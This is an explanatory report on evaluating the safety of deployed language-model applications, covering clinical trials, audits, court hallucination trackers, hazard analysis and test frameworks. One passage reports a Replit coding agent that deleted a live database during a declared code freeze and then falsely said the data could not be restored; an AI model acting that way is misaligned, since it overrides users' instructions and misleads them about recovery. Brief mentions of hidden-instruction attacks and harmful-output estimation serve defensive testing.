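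Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. The adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two groups, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A value below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

#### Why the crude and adjusted results point in opposite directions

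The raw counts slightly favour working without the tool (odds ratio about 1.08), but the adjusted figure favours the tool. Michigan Public reported the adjusted 23% reduction in the odds as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, while University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

The patients were very unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics where most patients saw a clinician with the tool, the tool's total will look worse even if it helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

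| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of failures in each clinic, but it appears to cause failures when the clinics' results are pooled, because most of the patients it was used for came from the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The solution is to compare patients within the same clinic and then combine the comparisons, which is roughly what the adjustment does.

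The adjustment also accounted for differences between individual clinical officers, so the mix of clinics may not explain the whole shift. The adjusted figure is still the better estimate. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, and it favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though with wide uncertainty at each. Because the result depends so much on the adjustment, it is weak evidence of a benefit, but it also gives little reason to believe the tool caused harm.

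#### Records, prescriptions and red alerts

As in the earlier study, reviewers gave better ratings to clinicians who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But when Agweyu and colleagues counted specific actions, they found almost no improvement. Clinicians with the tool made the right choice about antibiotics, which could mean not prescribing any, for 42% of feverish patients, compared with 46% for clinicians without it. The tool did not increase new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the share of those patients who started treatment. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient, which more than covered the model's cost of 4 cents, but not necessarily the cost of building and running the whole application.

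The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% as clearly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged that the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

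Clinicians ignored the alert in at most 232 of these 716 unjustified decisions. In at least 484, the clinician followed some or all of the advice and the panel still disagreed with the decision. In most of these cases, the clinician probably did one thing the alert recommended and left out another. An interface that lists each recommendation separately and keeps the unfinished ones visible might help more than a more prominent alert. Some clinicians may also have had good reasons that they didn't write down, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

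Forcing clinicians to obey red alerts would be a poor solution, because about one in 24 contained unsafe or inappropriate advice. Red alerts are only part of the tool's output, so the panel's review cannot show how many dangerous plans received a green tick.

### Why better ratings did not become a measured benefit

Part of the explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, as they had assumed, although they attribute some of the uncertainty to a lower rate than expected. But they unrealistically assumed that the tool would prevent half of all failures. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, about the size of the adjusted estimate, would take roughly 36,000 patients by a standard calculation using the trial's other assumptions. According to Michigan Public, the co-author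 Bilal Mateen puts the number needed to detect a meaningful difference at about 139,000.

Severe outcomes were even rarer. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The paper's summary describes the assistance as "safe", but its discussion includes a warning that the trial could not rule out rare harms. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom a missed warning sign would matter most.

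Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the cold still goes away. Other errors do harm only after years, and a 14-day follow-up can't detect a stroke that better blood pressure control would have prevented. A longer trial might show such benefits, but only if the tool changed treatment, which it didn't seem to do for high blood pressure.

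The two groups' exposure to the tool may also have differed less than it appeared. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably used it before. If they had learned from it, they would have kept part of the benefit. A configuration error also briefly gave some clinicians in that group access to the tool, affecting 45 visits.

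#### Ratings from physicians who had seen the patient

An experiment in Nigeria suggests another explanation, that reviewers who see only the records may overestimate the improvement. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each health worker examined a patient, wrote a plan and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which came first.

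The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after using the tool and said that it improved care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost the same share of the revised ones, a difference of 0.9 percentage points that could easily be chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points, but useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

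University physicians who had only the written notes for 59 selected patients found errors in about 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. But the physicians who had met those patients saw an improvement of less than 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The difference came mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the ratings alone can't show which group of physicians judged these cases better. The university physicians had more training and may have been right about the long-term benefit of more aggressive treatment, but the clinic physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

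Laboratory tests provided a more objective check. After the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. Before and after the comments, they failed to order a blood test for about nine in ten patients who turned out to be anaemic.

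The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. They reported a mistake by the model in 0.5% of visits, yet more than half said in a final survey that it had made mistakes. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that they underreported errors because each report required a written explanation. Requiring a written reason for overriding an alert could similarly discourage hospital staff from overriding it, since accepting the advice would be less work.

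This experiment doesn't directly contradict the Kenyan results, because the health workers had less training than clinical officers, used a different tool and knew that someone else would treat the patient. Its main lesson is that hospitals evaluating an assistant by having experts read the notes should also have some of those experts examine the patients.

### A supervised conversation before the appointment

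AI Consult communicates only with clinicians, who might catch a dangerous answer before it reaches a patient. An application that talks directly to patients lacks that check, so its first trials need some other protection. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 adults who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described the problem in a text chat. AMIE asked questions and ended with a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the conversation and a summary.

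A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to interrupt if any of four conditions arose:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- a potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers also paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data, then continued without changing the procedure.

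No conversation met a condition for stopping, but the supervisor stepped in three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it mistook a past operation for an upcoming one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, and its first choice was right for 56%. Reviewers rated its treatment plans, which neither patients nor clinicians saw, as about as safe as the clinicians' plans but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's conversation.

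Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also low-risk, because clinic staff had screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Two patients still raised one of the excluded subjects during the chat, which shows that screening by the stated reason for a visit is unreliable. No patient turned out to need emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise someone who did.

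The researchers replaced the underlying model halfway through the study, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, because responses had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the safety data cover only about 50 conversations with each version. Google funded the work, and the study had no comparison group of patients who attended without using AMIE.

The clinician at the appointment was meant to be a second protection, but this was also incomplete. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the conversation or its summary. Live supervision by a physician is a sensible way to begin, but it probably takes more of physicians' time than the chat saves. To use AMIE routinely, a clinic would have to supervise it less closely, for example by reviewing conversations afterwards, and would need a new trial to find out whether that is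 safe.

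## Audits, incidents and court records from systems in use

Trials take place under conditions that researchers choose, often with extra coaching or supervision. Once an application is in routine use, evidence about its errors comes from audits and incident records. An auditor can calculate an error rate by counting the faulty outputs among a known number. Incident records cannot provide a rate because they describe only the failures that somebody noticed.

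### An audit of hospital record summaries

Epic, whose software holds patients' records in many American hospitals, has a tool called IP Insights that summarises a patient's notes. In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated the tool across seven hospitals, collecting 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results.

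The summaries contained about 60 facts each, so checking them all by hand would have required more than 40,000 judgements. The researchers instead built an automatic detector that split each summary into single facts and checked each for hallucination. They developed it on 30 summaries. On five others, its results matched physicians' judgements for 96.95% of 295 facts. They then ran it on the remaining 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of the facts as hallucinated, or about seven per summary.

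The agreement figure is limited evidence of the detector's accuracy, because if 12% of facts are hallucinated, a detector that never flags anything will agree with the physicians on 88% of facts. The detector and the physicians disagreed on about 3% of facts. If that rate holds for all the summaries, physicians would have put the hallucination rate between 9% and 15%, depending on whether the disagreements were false alarms or misses. Five summaries are too few to be confident that it holds. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts "fabricated", but some of them may be true facts that the detector flagged by mistake. Even at a 9% rate, a typical summary would contain about five hallucinations.

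The rate also doesn't measure how much harm the errors could do, because it counts a wrong date for an old scan the same as an invented blood thinner.

IP Insights, a tool that summarizes hospital notes, used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so this leaves out less than 94% of the important information. But if a drug reaction is recorded only in a note the tool didn't use, the summary can't mention it, and a doctor can't tell from the summary that it is missing. Listing the notes used for each summary, with their dates, would at least show the doctor where else to look.

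The summaries were also inconsistent. Of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning, so two doctors who summarise the same record could start from different accounts of the patient. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Because the average summary contained several flagged facts, that level of comfort is more worrying than the distrust Yesil Science sees in the same figure.

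A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York offers some evidence of how reviewers handle such errors. It used another AI tool, inside Epic's software, to draft summaries of hospital stays for 100 general medicine admissions. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, so the lower editing rate was not a sign of better quality.

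Audits like these may be rare because of how organisations acquire the tools. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) argues that most summarising tools come as part of an existing records contract, so staff switch them on during an upgrade and skip the checks that a new purchase would trigger. IdemLabs is arguing for third-party audits and may overstate how common this is. Still, a hospital can easily prevent it by requiring the same tests for a new feature as for a new product.

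### Voting information from seven AI services

Voting rules change often and differ between states, and a wrong date can keep someone from voting. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries. The test used questions copied word for word from Google's search suggestions.

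*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates varied widely between services. About a third of Claude's answers had errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

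Attempts to ask voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An audit that reports only wrong answers would not show this difference.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. The choice of what to count probably also explains part of the difference between this figure and the 13.9%, which covers only errors in what the answers stated, not missing information.

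#### Safeguards in the product and in the bare model

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Programmers use such an interface to send text directly to a model from their own software, which may bypass the standing instructions, web search or link to an official election site that a company's public chatbot can add. NPR reported this reply in November 2026, along with the nonprofit's response that it had found comparable results on the web version. Missing safeguards therefore probably don't account for most of Claude's errors.

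Testing one version of a system and using another was a problem before this dispute. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts judged half of the answers they tested from five models inaccurate. The testers used developer interfaces, and acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

As with clinical products, auditors should test the version that people use. A county election office that builds its own assistant through a developer interface can't assume that it gets the public chatbot's protections, even if the model has the same name. The office has to find out which protections are missing, add its own and test the result.

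Applications with good sources still need testing. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, The Washington Post, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 of the guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every American county. OpenAI and Anthropic had both advertised partnerships that supplied trusted election information, but ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that appeared to contain AI-written mistakes.

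The chatbots also failed to name the voter's congressional district 48% of the time. Ordinary software can look up a district from an address, so a designer could use it to supply the district and leave the model to explain it.

### Court records of false citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the largest public collection of incidents, a database of decisions about hallucinated material in legal cases, most of it fake citations. According to the software vendor Vaquill (2026), the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

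Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions at his discretion. The database is not meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

Other collections use different criteria. Matthew Lee, a barrister, tracks cases in the United Kingdom. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), he warns that his total includes suspected and disputed errors, and that an entry doesn't prove anyone used AI. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports a third count, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

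| Collection | Area and period | What counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Worldwide, all years | A court found or implied reliance on hallucinated material, with some exceptions | 2,184 by 10 October 2026 |
| Lee | United Kingdom, all years | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations | 100 by 28 October 2026 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | England and Wales, 2026 | Undisclosed use of AI or other problems with AI tools in published judgments | At least 25 by 26 November 2026 |

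The Bureau's count includes failures that no citation checker would catch. In one case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Copilot seems to have done roughly what the officer asked, so the missing safeguard was a rule about which documents staff may write with AI.

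Some trackers rely on news reports instead of court judgments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies news articles about AI. OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) classifies a general article on hallucinations for legal professionals as describing an incident because the article discusses real cases. Such a monitor partly measures how much journalists write about a subject.

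#### Who files them

Most of the recorded cases involve people without a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, found in an October 2025 analysis of Charlotin's database that they made up most of the American cases. In Lee's collection, 64% of entries involve people or companies representing themselves, 18% involve lawyers or their teams, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

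These shares don't show that lawyers make fewer errors per document. Lee says his figures can't be used to compare error rates, since nobody knows how many documents each group wrote with AI. Lawyers may also catch more errors before filing. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. Chatbots may be more error-prone than legal research tools, but they are also cheaper and far more widely used, which could also explain the finding.

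Lawyers can check a citation in the commercial databases they pay for, and they risk professional penalties if they don't. A tenant fighting an eviction with a free chatbot may not have access to those databases or the training to know that a check is necessary. A warning to "verify all citations" is therefore least useful to people representing themselves, the group that appears most often in the records. A chatbot that looked up each case and linked to the text would help them more.

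### A nonexistent precedent in a prosecution file

A false citation got past the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, even though it already had rules on AI. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. Her written record of the decision cited a 2024 judgment called *R v J* three times. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

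The CPS disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers on 7 October, more than five months after the prosecutor wrote it. The lawyers discovered that *R v J* did not exist. The prosecutor then said she had meant a real decision from 2009, but the lawyers argued that this decision did not contain the legal principles she had attributed to *R v J*.

The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026). But they decided that the error did not affect the outcome, because they rejected the criticisms of the principles themselves. The boy lost his challenge to the prosecution.

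Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that The Guardian understood the false case to have come from an AI summary in an internet search. The judgment doesn't mention AI, and the CPS confirmed only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. The CPS also said it had a strict policy against using AI for legal decisions and required human checks for accuracy.

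If The Guardian is right, the policy had an obvious weakness, because a search engine can show an AI summary to someone who never chose to use AI and who may not think of a rule about AI tools. The policy was also only an instruction, and the second prosecutor's confirmation did not expose the error. Software that looked up every citation before anyone could finalise the record would probably have flagged *R v J* in April. It would not have settled the later argument about the 2009 decision, which is a real case that someone has to read.

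This was at least the second such error at the CPS in 2026. In an earlier extradition case, its lawyers cited cases invented by AI, but the errors were discovered before the hearing and did not affect the judgment. After the second error, the CPS told staff to cite case law only from trusted legal sources, which is sensible but again relies on staff following an instruction.

### An airline's chatbot and its refund policy

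A Canadian case that began before ChatGPT was widely used is one of the clearest examples of an organisation being held responsible for its chatbot's answers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

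In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. Moffatt had applied for a bereavement fare after flying, as the chatbot had said he could. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay the difference. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

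The link was the only safeguard in place that would have helped Moffatt, and it depended on him checking an answer he had no reason to doubt. If the chatbot had displayed the refund rule directly from the policy page, its answer could not have contradicted the page. A cheaper alternative would have been to test the chatbot regularly with common refund questions and compare its answers with the page.

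Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and given the date, the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The case is therefore poor evidence about hallucination, but it is more useful on a company's responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers, because the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology.

### An agent that deleted a live database

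In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change without his approval. But the agent ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

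Lemkin published the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but this was a model's output, not a record of what caused the deletion. The agent's permissions are more informative, because Replit then let it work on the same database as the live application, so any mistaken command could reach real data. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and no software enforced it.

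Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. With separate databases, a model working on the development copy cannot delete live data, whatever it does. The planning mode lets software enforce a request not to touch the code.

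The backup was the safeguard that worked, although the agent's false statement nearly kept Lemkin from using it. An application that can delete data should therefore show users the available backups directly instead of relying on the agent to describe them. Backups would have helped less if the agent had emailed the records to strangers, because restoring data does not make it private again.

### Why incident records give no error rate

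One well-documented incident is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. It can also show that a particular safeguard failed in real use, as the freeze did at Replit and the accuracy checks did at the CPS. Incidents are often weaker evidence about causes. The judgment in the CPS case doesn't explain where *R v J* came from, Air Canada did not describe its chatbot, and most of the public account of the Replit deletion comes from Lemkin's posts and the company's replies.

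Incident records also omit how often each system was used, so they can't be used alone to calculate error rates. Suppose the records contain 50 false citations from one tool and 5 from another. If lawyers wrote a million documents with the first tool and 10,000 with the second, the second tool's error rate is ten times as high, although it appears far less often in the records.

The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. Charlotin's database held 212 cases in mid-July 2025, according to a message from Jones (2025) to a system safety mailing list. It held 1,545 in early June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,184 in October. It grew by about four cases a day between the first two counts and five a day between the last two. These rates reflect when cases were added to the database, which may be months after people filed the documents,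 because courts can take months to rule.

Leaving the delays aside, the number of recorded cases is roughly

recorded cases = documents written with AI × share with a false citation × share of those that a court notices and reports

The number of recorded cases can rise even when the error rate falls. Suppose people file 100,000 court documents drafted with language models in one year, 1% contain a false citation, and courts report a tenth of those. The record will show 100 cases. Suppose that the next year use triples to 300,000 documents, better tools halve the error rate to 0.5%, and courts that have learned what to look for report a fifth of the errors. The record will then show 300 cases.

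The true numbers are unknown, so the growth of the database is also compatible with an error rate that has stayed the same or risen. But the growth shows that better models have not yet eliminated the problem. Lee writes that he expected them to eliminate it when he reported his first British case in February 2025, and that he was wrong.

Courts also expose errors more readily than most institutions, because the other side in a lawsuit has a reason to check every citation and judges often publish what they find. Even so, many lower courts never publish their decisions, and Lee told The Guardian that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg". No opposing party checks a hospital summary for mistakes, and if a doctor deletes an invented diagnosis, there may be no record of it. The longer list of legal incidents therefore doesn't show that AI is safer in hospitals.

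An organisation can estimate its own error rate by checking a random sample. If a law firm checks every citation in 300 randomly chosen documents and finds false ones in three, its estimated rate is 1% of documents, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2% to 3%. Repeating the check with the same criteria would show whether the rate is changing. A sample of that size would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, such as the deletion of a live database. Incident records from other organisations are more useful for these rare failures, because designers can use them to choose which ones to reproduce on a test copy.

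## Testing before release, safety arguments and legal rules

Before release, a hospital has no audits or incident reports on its own application, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Safety engineers prepare for that decision with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the product could hurt someone and examine each one.

### One hazard, worked through

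Suppose the 78-year-old woman from the earlier example takes a blood thinner, and an assistant drafts advice on her dose. The hazard is a dose too high for her weakened kidneys, and the harm is serious bleeding. Too low a dose is a separate hazard, since it could lead to a stroke. The advised dose could be too high because the search missed her latest kidney result, the model gave the standard dose without adjusting it, or the result on file was out of date.

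The figures below are illustrative, but a real team would need to estimate the same quantities. The hospital expects 100,000 drafts a year.

| Measure | What the team's tests found | Overdoses left per 100,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 draft in 200 recommends too high a dose | 500 |
| Fixed rule that compares the dose with the latest kidney result | Caught 90 of 100 planted errors | 50 |
| Review by the clinician | Caught 40% of the errors the rule had missed | 30 |
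| Approval by a pharmacist if the patient has poor kidney function | Caught two-thirds of the errors the clinicians had missed | 10 |

If one overdose in 50 causes serious bleeding, the ten that remain each year would cause about one serious bleed every five years. This estimate is rough because a rule that catches 90 of 100 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 82% to 95%. At 82%, about 18 overdoses would remain instead of 10. The rule also can't catch an overdose that comes from an outdated kidney result, so it should hold back any draft for a patient without a recent result.

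Someone then has to accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls this person the risk owner. In a hospital, it would probably be the medical director, who has the authority to delay the release. Under the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop adding measures once the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

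Suppose the pharmacist checks 4,000 drafts a year at five minutes each. That takes about 333 hours and prevents 20 overdoses, or about 17 hours per overdose prevented. A second pharmacist who repeated every check and caught half of the ten remaining overdoses would need about 67 hours for each. The medical director might reasonably insist on the first check and decline the second. She should also find out how many overdoses clinicians prescribe without the assistant, because if the assistant causes fewer, refusing to release it would leave patients worse off.

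The team records the hazard, its causes, the measures, the test results and the owner's decision in a hazard log. If an overdose happens later, the team can use the log to see which estimate to question first.

### How little clean tests can prove

The ten remaining overdoses amount to 1 in 10,000 drafts, but that figure comes from multiplying several uncertain estimates. The team might prefer to test the finished application directly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

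(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If a pharmacist takes five minutes to check each answer, that is 2,500 hours of work. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 47,000 tests to make the same claim.

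The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the checker notices every failure. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 patient records, for example, are not independent and reveal little about new patients. If the checker misses half the failures, the bound doubles. The result applies only to the version tested.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that organisations often demand more reliability from critical software than anyone can demonstrate. They were responding to requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the same rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand.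 They also considered other evidence, such as the reliability of a system's parts and the quality of the engineering. Combining this evidence supports a somewhat stronger claim, but still falls far short of showing less than one failure in a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate such high reliability.

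Few language model applications need to be that reliable. A hospital could run 30,000 tests, but they would be expensive, and the team would have to repeat them after every important change. The team can instead make a weaker claim, or choose a safeguard that doesn't depend on a failure rate, such as leaving out the prescribing tool.

### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Some rare failures occur because a model's answers vary randomly, so a model that answers a question safely a hundred times may answer it harmfully on the thousandth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models that anyone can download on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave each one a single answer in its most likely wording, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer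 when it gave 10,000 varied answers to each.

Generating 10,000 answers to every question is slow, so the researchers used importance sampling, an established method for estimating rare events:

1. Build an unsafe version of the model. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the average difference to its activity while it wrote.
2. Generate answers from the unsafe version, and have another model mark the harmful ones.
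3. For each harmful answer, calculate how likely the original model was to write that exact text, compared with the unsafe version. This ratio is the answer's weight.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers.

Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so once in five. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, with an average weight of 1/2,000. Those weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would probably have included no harmful ones. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition to reach matching estimates. It also worked for hallucination and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, though the researchers tested each on only 20 leading questions.

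The estimates can change greatly with the wording. Qwen2.5-7B had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 45% chance for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. Angell and colleagues therefore used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so both sets probably contained versions of the same requests, and predicting the risk of an entirely new request is harder.

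The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital that rents a commercial model doesn't have. It also relies on a second model to recognise harm, and the researchers tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. More importantly for the dose example, it measures how often a model fails on a given input. If the search leaves out the kidney result, the problem is in the input, so the hospital would still need to test many different patient records.

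Without that access, a team can repeat each question and count the bad answers, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) propose in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They gave a Gemini model the rules for classifying a borrower and asked it 100 times at each setting. Some wordings led it to rate a medium-risk borrower as high-risk, and asking it to review the key figure didn't fix the problem. The same counts can show how well a protective measure works. If bad answers fall from 5% to 1%, the measure has removed 80% of them. The researchers acknowledge that rare events may go unobserved. For example, a hundred repetitions will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

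### Turning risks into tests

Official guidance offers a structure for testing but lets each organisation decide what counts as a pass. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws on tests by more than 30 companies and feedback from more than 60. It covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

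A team first chooses the relevant risks and sets a threshold for each, then runs the tests and compares the results with the thresholds. It tests the whole application first, because that is what users encounter. If the results are poor, it tests individual parts, such as document search or the input and output filters, to find the cause. For undesirable content and data leaks, the guide also recommends checking whether the application has become too cautious to be useful, because an overly cautious application would score well on a test of harmful answers alone.

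IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one for general customer questions. That is reasonable, but it lets a company set a low threshold and report that its product passed. A threshold is more credible if it comes from a hazard analysis. In the dose example, the pass mark is 90% because the fixed rule has to catch about that share of overdoses for the medical director's decision to be justified.

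*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) adds a sixth risk, that an application's behaviour changes after an update. Zhou developed the framework partly from work on an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. The examples below adapt the framework's tests to the medication assistant.

| Risk | Type of test | Example |
|---|---|---|
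| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with answers that experts have approved | The answer must include the reduced dose and the kidney test |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the application should refuse or redirect | A patient asks whether to stop all her tablets |
| Privacy and security | Invented personal details hidden in the data | The draft must not mention another patient's invented name |
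| Bias | Pairs of cases that differ in one personal detail | The same record for a patient from a different ethnic group |
| Change over time | A fixed set of tests, repeated after each update | A new model must still reduce the dose |
| Deliberate attacks and misuse | Attempts to defeat the safeguards | A referral letter contains hidden instructions |

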